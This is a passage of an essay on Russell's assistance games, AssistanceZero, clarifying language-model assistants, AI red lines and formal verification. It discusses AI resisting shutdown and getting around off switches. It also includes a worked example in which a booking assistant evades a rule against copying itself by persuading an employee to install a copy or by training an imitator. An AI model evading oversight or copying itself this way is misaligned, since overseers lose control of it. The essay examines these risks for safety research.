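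In the talk he also gave a new reason to distrust language models. Developers train them to imitate people, not to optimize a fixed objective as in the standard model. Because people have goals, he argued, a model that imitates them is likely to acquire those goals and pursue them for itself. He mentioned chatbots that had tried to persuade people to marry them. The 2016 paper on assistance games described the same flaw in a robot that learns from a coffee drinker and then wants coffee for itself. His account fits the first stage of training best, because developers then train the models on people's ratings of their answers.

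### A Minecraft assistant

Another way to meet the objection is to build an assistance game around deep learning. In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and seven co-authors, including Russell and Dragan, did this in a simplified version of the block-building game Minecraft. A human and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions. Only the human can see the blueprint, and the assistant learns about the goal only by watching. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose one for each mistake. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

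Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which failed. Because the assistant didn't know the goal, it lost points for most of its early attempts and learned to build almost nothing. After much tuning, it built about 7 percent of the house, but only when the researchers rewarded it solely for its own actions. They warn that this setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building.

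Their own algorithm extends AlphaZero and separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network proposes promising actions for the assistant, estimates how well the game will go, assigns probabilities to which block belongs at each position, and predicts what the human will do next. The assistant then uses these outputs to plan.

1. It imagines taking an action and draws a likely human response from the network's prediction.
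2. It scores the result by averaging over the possible houses, weighted by their probabilities.
3. It repeats this for many sequences of actions and favours those that score best.

After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to match the planner's choices, the real blueprints and what the human did.

A programmer can read this system's uncertainty directly from the probability the network assigns to each block. In tests with a simulated human, the assistant built 27 percent of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

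They then switched off the planner after training and let the network choose actions directly, and the assistant did just as well. This saves computing power, but it also brings back Shah's objection, because the planner was the part people had written. Without it, the assistant's choices come from a learned program that may or may not be weighing possible goals. A version without memory built nothing useful, so a successful assistant does need to keep track of what has happened so far, but this doesn't show that it reasons about what the human wants.

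The algorithm also needs a model of human behaviour for training, and the team compared eight. After five minutes, real people had built 42 percent of a house. Models that assumed nearly optimal play had built 96 or 97 percent, and models that only imitated recorded players had built at most 18 percent. The three models that combined imitation with planning came closest to real people, at 40, 42 and 44 percent. Assistants trained with the nearly optimal models did worst across the simulated humans. This supports the critics who say the approach needs a realistic account of human behaviour. But the combined model the team chose drew on only 18 recorded games by five people, so a realistic account required little data for this task.

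Laidlaw and colleagues compared the result with two assistants trained more like commercial ones. One predicted the human's next action, as autocomplete does. The other started from the same predictions and learned to imitate an expert human assistant. The table shows how each did with the simulated human they judged most realistic.

| Assistant | Human's building actions | Share of house the assistant built |
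|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2% |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then each built one house several times: for practice, alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They did not know which assistant they had. They rated the helpfulness of the imitating assistant at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

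These results show that assistance games are no longer confined to toy problems with a handful of goals, but Minecraft suits the approach much better than ordinary life does. The human has a complete blueprint that never changes. The network learns to guess goals by comparing its guesses with the real blueprints, and there is no equivalent record of Harriet's preferences to train on. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior was roughly right, unlike in Carey's games. The human can correct the assistant but can't switch it off, so the experiment does not test the off-switch theorem.

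The assistants compared with AssistanceZero were also fairly weak. The one trained by imitation had examples of an expert assistant from only nine games, whereas companies have far more data. The team did not compare AssistanceZero with full training on human feedback. In that method, people usually judge single responses, and it is hard to judge whether a single action, such as a step to the left, was helpful.

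AssistanceZero also lacks a performance guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Russell and four Berkeley colleagues, proves one for small games. If human and assistant both follow the paper's algorithms for long enough, their average reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

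The running time grows with the number of possible preferences, so the method can't handle 10^400 of them. Real people also don't follow learning algorithms. Preferences may change between rounds, but the changes have to be fixed before play begins. The paper proves fundamental limits to learning when preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as Harriet's do when a feed reshapes them.

### Language-model assistants

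Laidlaw and colleagues sketched how to apply the method to chatbots. The messages would be the moves, and a large collection of written task descriptions would supply the hidden goals. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had done the task. Such an assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and it would gain less by fooling the user, because the judge would know the task.

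Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), including Hadfield-Menell, wrote in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents. Their system, GOOD, prompts a language model to list the goals a user might have, drop those that no longer fit the conversation and rank the rest. For example, a user who first asks for cake ingredients may later want a dairy-free vanilla cake for twelve, and GOOD updates the list to match.

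*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds a calculation of whether a question is worth asking. Suppose Harriet asks for "a good hotel", and the assistant thinks it 70 percent likely that she means a quiet one and 30 percent likely a central one. The right hotel is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0, so booking the quiet hotel is worth 0.7. Asking first always leads to the right hotel but subtracts 0.1, so it is worth 0.9 and the assistant asks. If she could instead correct a wrong booking afterwards at a loss of 0.1, booking at once would be worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.97, and the assistant would not ask.

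The method applies a calculation like the off-switch one to everyday requests. On a set of simulated cooking tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences when it had examples from other users, and about 50 percent without them. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. On a separate set of ambiguous questions, ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification as they spent more effort on reasoning.

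Both systems leave the network unchanged and write the uncertainty into the program around it. This answers Alexander's question about where the uncertainty could go, and it lets people read the list of candidate goals. However, a language model still proposes the goals and estimates how likely they are, by methods nobody fully understands. If the list omits the right goal, the assistant is like a machine whose prior excludes the truth, except that it can add the goal later. Ma and colleagues do not claim that their method is optimal, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested theirs only on simulated users.

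Other researchers have changed the network itself. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a model to decide when to ask a clarifying question, given a penalty for asking that is stated in the prompt. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how much the answer raises the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal.

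*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) comes close to the method that Laidlaw and colleagues sketched. A small language model learns from whole conversations with a simulated user who has a particular intention, and every trained version did better than the original. But the reward is the average rating across the conversation, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues would reward finishing the hidden task. An assistant trained for ratings may learn to seem helpful rather than be helpful, which is the fault they find with training on human feedback.

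In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train a coding assistant without guessing the programmer's goals. They take programs that people have written, pick a point in each, and find the longest stretch of following text that is predictable to a language model. The assistant learns to write that stretch and then stop, which leaves the real decisions to the programmer. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time.

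Ellis and colleagues, who include Dragan, describe their method as a special case of an assistance game, in which the person's control over what happens next serves as a proxy for an unknown reward. The method fits Russell's 2022 claim that a robot with no idea what people want would act to widen their options. But their assistant doesn't assign probabilities to what the programmer might want, so the off-switch theorem doesn't apply to it. It hands over decisions because they trained it to, and Shah's doubt about unfamiliar situations still applies.

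### Well-founded AI and formal oracles

In the 2024 talk, where he admitted that assistance-game systems could not yet replace chatbots, Russell also recommended two complementary directions.

"Well-founded AI" means building systems from parts that people understand, combined in ways they understand, so that engineers can analyse the whole as they would an aeroplane or a nuclear power plant. One tool for this is probabilistic programming, in which a designer writes a model of uncertain events and general-purpose algorithms work out what the evidence implies. According to Russell's 2022 essay, the new monitoring system for the nuclear test ban treaty began as a model of this kind that took a few minutes to write. With probabilistic programming, a designer could write in a prior over human preferences directly. This would remove the objection about learned systems, but it depends on a kind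 of AI that Russell predicted would return and that has not yet done so.

Formal oracles suit current methods better. A formal oracle only chooses the next mathematically correct step in solving a problem or proving a theorem. A neural network could make that choice, because ordinary software can check each step. Shah's difficulty then matters much less, since the validity of the proof doesn't depend on how the network reasons. Russell thought such systems would be reasonably easy to prove safe and could still have enormous economic value. He suggested them as a third option if the world ever had to choose between shutting AI down and continuing toward catastrophe.

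The guarantee covers only whether conclusions follow from premises. If an engineer forgets to include the wind in the description of a bridge, the oracle may validly prove that the bridge will stand. An oracle also can't run errands such as booking Harriet's hotel. It needs no model of human preferences, so its safety would not come from the assistance game.

### Did the program become irrelevant?

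One critic wrote that researchers now widely regard assistance games as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning, and cited Shah in support. Shah disagreed. He argued that assistance games address what an AI system should do, while deep learning addresses how to make it do that, so researchers can use deep learning to solve assistance games, as he had done himself.

He also thought chatbots had turned out much like the assistants the theory describes. He called that a successful prediction, though he doubted the theory had done much to bring it about. He gave Russell's center more credit for early work on learning from human feedback, which has largely replaced the hand-written objectives that Russell warned against. But he considered the second question more pressing and was working on that, and he described himself as mildly against further work on assistance games. Another researcher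 was moderately confident that assistance games are mostly irrelevant. A third replied that deep learning can be applied to them as readily as to anything else.

The Minecraft results favour the third researcher. Ellis and colleagues go further and say that methods which learn from human preferences, including the usual training on feedback, are special cases of the assistance game in which people act only to inform the machine. By that definition, most chatbot makers already use assistance games. But Russell's argument depends on the machine staying uncertain while it acts. The definition does not include this, and Laidlaw and colleagues complain that training on feedback does not encourage it.

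The framework therefore remains relevant to how an assistant should behave, and since 2025 researchers have used it to build language-model assistants that ask better questions. Its safety argument has not been extended to language models. The off-switch theorem applies to a machine that maximizes expected value using its own probabilities about what people want, and nobody has shown that a trained language model does this.

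## Is the turn to red lines a retreat?

No theorem about assistance games covers the language models that companies now sell. For those systems, Russell instead wants governments to set red lines, which are clearly defined behaviours that no AI system may show, and to block the release of any system whose developer can't prove that it won't cross them. A critic could take this as an admission of defeat, because Russell set out to prove that machines will benefit people and now asks developers to prove that their machines will not do a few terrible things.

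### What developers would have to prove

When Russell explained the demand in his July 2024 talk, he gave three examples of behaviour to forbid: an AI system copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers, and advising terrorists on how to build biological weapons. He chose extreme, clearly unsafe cases because the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour is fuzzy. He wants lawmakers to define them exactly enough, if possible, for software to detect violations automatically. He also wants the lines to be easy to defend in public, because he expects companies to lobby hard against them.

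The developer would have to supply the proof before release, as the makers of medicines, aircraft and nuclear power plants do. Russell would add two backups, a detector that nobody can remove and an off switch to use when the detector finds a violation.

None of this stops people who ignore the law. At present a computer runs almost any software it receives, unless a virus scanner objects. Russell would reverse that default with "proof-carrying code", a technique from the 1990s:

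1. The developer sends the program together with a formal proof that it obeys the rules.
2. The hardware that receives the program checks the proof.
3. If the proof is valid, the program runs. If it is faulty or missing, the hardware refuses.

Having hardware check the proof requires no certifying authority, and the computer's owner doesn't have to trust the developer. It is practical because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Max Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, says a checker needs only about 300 lines of Python. Russell suggests that approved software might also be designed not to run on hardware that doesn't check proofs. Anyone who wanted the software would then need the new hardware, which would speed up its adoption.

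The word "proof" has two meanings in this plan. Drug regulators accept evidence from trials, while proof-carrying code needs a mathematical proof. *AI red lines* (2025), a World Economic Forum article that Russell wrote with eight other experts, calls formal proof the "gold standard" but accepts other approaches. One is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

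### From the Senate to the United Nations

The demand developed over several years. Russell had already argued for regulation in his 2023 Senate testimony. In a statement on Senator Schumer's website, he asks that developers "demonstrate rigorously" to regulators that their systems are safe before release. This is broader than the demand in the talk because it covers safety as a whole.

In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists met in Beijing and agreed on a short list of red lines. According to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024), the list included bans on AI that improves or copies itself and on using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction.

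The World Economic Forum article of March 2025 is the most careful statement. It distinguishes limits on how people use AI, such as the European Union's restrictions on video surveillance, from limits on what an AI system may do. Limits on the system apply even when a user's request is legitimate. For example, an assistant must not spy through webcams, even to help someone. A good red line is clear, forbids something obviously unacceptable, and applies everywhere and at all times.

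Russell and his co-authors list nine candidate red lines, without advocating that governments adopt them. Besides the three from the talk, the list includes physical attacks on people, impersonating a human, defamation, unauthorized surveillance, disclosing private information and discrimination. They admit that several fail the tests they set for a red line. Defamation law and the categories protected from discrimination vary between countries. Advice on weapons is hard to define because its effect depends on what the user intends and already knows. So eight months after the talk, Russell had accepted that one of his three examples was not clear enough.

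In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines took the idea to the United Nations General Assembly. The call, as quoted in Marcus's *AI red lines*, urges governments to agree on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Russell endorsed it. Less than four weeks remain, and there is little sign of such an agreement. In February 2026, The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) was still discussing how records of AI incidents could help governments identify, refine and enforce the lines. It also expressed the hope that the lines would adapt as new harms appear, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that applies at all times. That month in Paris, according to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026), Russell said that AI systems' behaviour and test results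 were "flashing warning signals" that should spur policymakers to act.

### The case for a retreat

In the 2024 talk, Russell says it is hard to demand proof that a system is safe because "safe" is too general to define and depends on context and culture. Benefit looks at least as hard to define, so a critic may ask how he hopes to prove that a machine is beneficial.

The guarantee also covers much less. A machine that does nothing crosses no red line, and neither does a booking assistant that always sends Harriet to the wrong hotel, or a feed that changes her from someone who reads into someone who scrolls. None of the nine candidate red lines forbids a machine to change what people want. None directly forbids it to resist shutdown either, although Russell said in the talk that being able to turn a machine off is the core of the control problem.

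Shutdown now relies on a detector and a switch that engineers attach to the machine, whatever its goals are, instead of following from the machine's uncertainty. Carey's games showed that this arrangement is weak because a faulty machine will get around a hard-coded switch if it can. Assistance games were supposed to remove its reason to do so.

### Do red lines fall to the loophole principle?

A warning in *Human Compatible* seems to apply directly to red lines. Russell's loophole principle holds that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people will generally be unable to write prohibitions that stop it, because it will find another action with much the same effect. He objected to forbidding a robot to disable its off switch for this reason, and compared such rules to tax law.

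Red lines are prohibitions. Suppose a travel company rewards its AI booking assistant for the number of bookings it makes each day, and the law forbids the assistant from copying its own files to another computer without permission.

| What the assistant does | Bookings per day | Does the rule forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 100 | No |
| Copies its files to a second computer | 200 | Yes |
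| Talks an employee into installing a second copy | 195 | No |
| Trains a new program to imitate it | 190 | No |

A valid proof would rule out the forbidden action completely, which tax law can't do because a taxpayer can break the law and hope that nobody notices. But the assistant can still reach 195 bookings, so the rule reduces its reward by only 5 and fails to prevent a second assistant. If lawmakers added a rule against persuasion, the assistant would then train an imitator. A proof ensures that the machine follows the wording of the rule, which may still miss the rule's purpose.

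Russell has since co-authored a similar warning about measurable stand-ins for complicated ideas such as harm, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). A stand-in may match people's judgment well in ordinary situations and still fail once a system optimizes for it. The paper concludes that a safety rule may need to be highly accurate, especially for a system that plans well. It also requires rules that a system can satisfy completely, so that the system gains nothing by pushing further. Even so, the assistant still has a reason to look for a way around the rule, because it is rewarded for bookings.

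A partial answer is that the loophole principle concerns a machine that plans around a prohibition, whereas red lines bind the developer. If the developer can't prove that the machine will stay within them, the machine doesn't run, however clever it is. But companies also look for loopholes. In the talk, Russell complained that while the European AI Act was being drafted, there were repeated attempts to define general-purpose AI systems as not being AI, which would have left them unregulated.

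Red lines are therefore subject to the loophole principle whenever the definition is narrower than the harm and the machine has an incentive to cause the harm. Better drafting can narrow the gap, but removing the incentive requires a machine with different goals, which assistance games were meant to provide.

### The case against a retreat

Russell does not offer red lines as a replacement for assistance games. Near the start of the same talk he calls provably beneficial systems the only option, and he presents assistance games before he reaches red lines. The World Economic Forum article describes red lines as a foundation for building "provably safe and beneficial AI systems". Russell kept working on assistance games after the talk, co-writing the 2025 paper on the Minecraft experiment and the 2026 paper on optimal learning algorithms.

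His remark about the word "safe" also weakens the case for assistance games less than it seems to. Nobody has to define benefit to set up an assistance game, because the payoff is whatever the human wants, but a regulator has to write one rule that applies to every product and that a court can interpret. If safety varies with context and culture, that is a good reason both to keep the word out of a statute and to build machines that learn from each person what counts as safe. The proof of benefit still depends on a good prior and a realistic human model, but critics had pointed this out long before the talk.

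Russell also applies red lines to machines he never claimed his program would cover. He calls it "hopeless" to take existing AI systems and try to make them safe, like waiting for an alien spaceship to land and then trying to make whatever is inside safe for humanity. An assistance game is a design for a new machine and provides no way to certify one that someone else has built differently.

Russell blames the companies for choosing a technology about which nobody can make high-confidence statements. He imagines that the aviation industry gave up on aeroplanes and instead bred larger and larger birds, with wingspans of up to 200 feet, until they could carry passengers. In tests the birds ate the passengers or dropped them in the ocean, so the regulator refused to certify them. The breeders then lobbied Congress to eliminate the regulations. Russell's point is that if nobody can certify the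 birds, the breeders should change their technology.

Red lines are partly a way to apply this pressure. According to the World Economic Forum article, a red line should be too hard to satisfy with a simple filter on a system's outputs. Companies would have to learn to build systems that engineers can analyse. That could favour the "well-founded" designs Russell recommends, into which a designer can write uncertainty about human preferences. The strategy is plausible, but it would not necessarily lead to assistance games, because a company could satisfy every red line with a machine that engineers can analyse but that pursues a fixed objective, as in the standard model.

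Russell was already concerned about enforcement before the talk. In the longer of his 2022 essays, he considered what would happen after researchers had solved the technical problems. He was fairly hopeful that governments could agree on standards, since failures would damage whole industries, and he noted that phone apps already have to meet standards that software can check. He was "less sanguine" about enforcement. He worried that the next Dr. Evil could remove the safety catch and release a badly designed system, and he saw no grounds for optimism in the record of the fight against malware. He mentioned two novels in which societies ban intelligent machines altogether, and hoped that a solution to malware might suggest something less drastic. The hardware he proposed in 2024 is an answer to this problem, because it treats every program as malware until proven otherwise.

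### What a proof would need

The plan depends on whether developers can produce the proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which appeared two months before the talk, describes what that would take. Its approach has three parts, which the booking assistant can illustrate:

- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. For instance, the assistant must never gain access to a computer whose owner has not allowed it.
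- A world model describes how the assistant's outputs affect the world, including how other computers will respond to them.
- A verifier proves that the assistant meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it will fail.

Without a world model, the verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs. It might prove that the assistant never sends a certain command. But whether a command amounts to a break-in depends on what it does to the computer that receives it.

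Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every situation. Most red lines belong at level 3, which covers hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize. They also suggest using assistance games as a source of specifications, so that a verifier would check whether a machine is provably beneficial to the human in the game. On this view, engineers could use the same tools to prove that a machine stays within red lines and that it benefits people, and they could begin with the red lines because those are easier.

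In the same passage, the authors concede more about assistance games than Russell did in the 2022 essay or the 2024 talk. They write that a proof of benefit may require assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to their preferences, and that many of the challenges facing reward learning also apply to assistance games. These include the ambiguity of behaviour, the sensitivity to wrong human models, and the difficulty of interpreting what the machine has learned. A paper with seventeen authors is weak evidence of what any one of them thinks, but this one names Russell as a core author.

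### The critics and their replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters promise too much. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that the three-part approach only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the world model matches the world. He adds that even a small language model contains billions of numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle.

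Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper, responds to the point about size by arguing that nobody needs to verify the network. The network can propose an action along with a proof that the action meets the specification, and a "gatekeeper" between the network and the world lets the action through only if the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise allow the AI at the centre to be impossible to interpret. This is compatible with Russell's remark about the alien spaceship, despite the apparent clash, if engineers design everything that surrounds the AI and check everything it outputs. Russell's formal oracles would also work this way.

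World models are harder to defend. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of proof-carrying code says a developer could in principle prove that a program always behaves as specified, but knows of no technique that comes close to proving that the program is no threat to anything else. A series of innocent requests might happen to trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. To rule that out, the proof would have to cover every way other people's software can fail.

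This is a serious problem for the red line against breaking into other computers. A developer could prove something narrower, such as that the assistant contacts only servers on an approved list, but the assistant could still break into one of those servers. Omohundro wants to verify the infrastructure instead. If every server came with a proof that no outsider could get in, even a dangerous assistant couldn't break in. But the assistant's developer can't prove this for everyone else's servers, and Omohundro expects the period before such infrastructure exists to be the most dangerous.

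Even verified software can have bugs. *Who Watches the Watchers*, by kirancodes, describes two in lean-zip, a file-compression program with machine-checked proofs. One was in the part that opens archives, and nobody had proved anything about that part. The other was in the runtime of Lean, the language the proofs are written in, and every Lean proof assumes that the runtime is correct. Hardware that runs only proven programs would depend on similar unproven assumptions, which a capable machine might exploit.

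Nora Ammann, another co-author, defends the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that a guarantee is always about a model, but says a model can be correct without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be right even if it can't predict the exact temperature. Designers can also monitor a system after release and switch to a simpler, more cautious one when events don't match the model.

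The original paper gives a formula for how errors in the model add up. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, then a guarantee that is perfect within the model holds in the real world for n steps with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a machine takes one step a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step. The guarantee then holds with at least 92 percent probability over a day, but only 55 percent over a week. This is why Ammann and her co-authors suggest approving systems for short periods. If nobody can renew the approval in time, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode.

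One critic called the approach "vaporware" because nobody had demonstrated it. A defender replied that the paper was less than a year old and that its supporters were counting on AI to get better at writing proofs. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD by 2026, and AI has since passed that level. Finding a proof is now much less of an obstacle than it was in 2024, but it is still difficult to decide what to prove and to describe the world in which the proof has to hold.

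Ammann thinks the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains, which scientists understand well. She does not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally.

Chatbots are the systems Russell most wants to regulate. If governments required a mathematical proof that a chatbot will never help a terrorist build a weapon, no method Ammann describes could provide one for a general-purpose chatbot. The red line would effectively ban these chatbots until companies changed their technology. Russell seems ready to accept this, since in his story the regulator was right to ground the birds. If governments accepted a safety case instead, some companies might be able to comply, but the public would get evidence of safety rather than the mathematical guarantee Russell asks for in the talk.

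### Do red lines escape the objections to assistance games?

Red lines are less vulnerable than assistance games to the objection that the machine's model of people may be wrong. If a gatekeeper blocks every output that would copy the assistant's files, neither the assistant's beliefs about Harriet nor a sign error like the one in Carey's games can cause it to copy them. The gatekeeper resembles the small, simple safety module that Carey asked for. But the designers can still get the definition of copying or the world model wrong.

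The detector and off switch help only if they don't repeat the proof's mistake. Suppose one system in 100 can cross a red line despite its proof, and detectors miss one violation in 100. If the two failures are independent, one system in 10,000 can cross the line unnoticed. If the detector uses the same definition of copying as the proof, it will probably miss the same cases the proof left out, and the figure could be as high as one in 100.

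The objection about human irrationality is also much weaker against red lines, since nobody needs to know what Harriet wants to forbid a program to copy itself. But it applies again when the machine can act through people. If the assistant emails a hotel clerk, for example, the verifier needs some account of what the clerk might do to prove that the email won't lead to a break-in. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a range of possible behaviours and proving that the rule holds for each.

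If the range includes everything a clerk could possibly do, almost no email will pass, because some conceivable clerk would answer a polite question about breakfast by sending the hotel's password. If the designers leave that clerk out, they are assuming something about how people behave. That assumption is weaker than the one an assistance game needs, since it concerns only what people might do, not what they want, but it is still hard to make. A commenter on Ammann's article asked how anyone could specify that an AI will not exploit human psychology, or describe human psychology cautiously enough to prove it. Ammann herself says the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

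Red lines don't entirely avoid the problem of changing preferences. A regulator who forbids break-ins doesn't have to decide whether Harriet the reader or Harriet the scroller should judge the result, but the phrase "without permission" makes the rule depend on what someone wants. The assistant could raise the idea of a second copy with an employee every day until he came to like it. He would then give permission sincerely, just as Harriet would sincerely agree to keep her feed.

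A ban on all copying, even with permission, would stop companies from running many copies of the same model and starting more when demand rises, which they do routinely. The red line in the World Economic Forum article bars systems only from copying themselves "autonomously", so lawmakers would have to define that word.

A red line therefore avoids the objections better when more of the behaviour takes place inside the computer. A ban on copying certain files requires little knowledge of people, but banning advice about weapons requires a great deal, because the effect of the advice depends on who is asking and why.

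### A change of audience

Russell still aims for provably beneficial AI, but he has changed whom he addresses and what he asks of them. *Human Compatible* called on researchers to build a different kind of machine. With red lines, he makes a demand of governments, which have to deal with companies that are building the old kind. Nobody has a working assistance game for real people, so a government can't order a company to install one, but it can refuse to let the company release a product that might copy itself.

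Russell has retreated on method. In 2019 he had little faith in written prohibitions and wanted machines designed with an incentive to defer to people. He now wants prohibitions, detectors and off switches for machines that may have no such incentive. He thereby concedes that people will need protection from these machines long before any based on assistance games are ready to replace them, but he concedes nothing about how an assistance game works.

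The turn to red lines would be a retreat in aim if Russell stopped asking for machines that benefit people and settled for machines that avoid a few harms. He has not done so in the talk or in the papers he has co-written since. *Stuart Russell IASEAI AMA*, a second-hand summary of a question session, reports that he still wants mathematical guarantees, particularly about a formal specification of what users want. The wording may not be his, but the goal goes well beyond red lines.

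The risk is that lawmakers who adopt red lines may think they have dealt with the problem, although a system can satisfy all of them and still manipulate its users. Russell and his co-authors call red lines a starting point and say that they don't cover every undesirable behaviour, so a government that adopted only red lines would be adopting his minimum standard and not his program.
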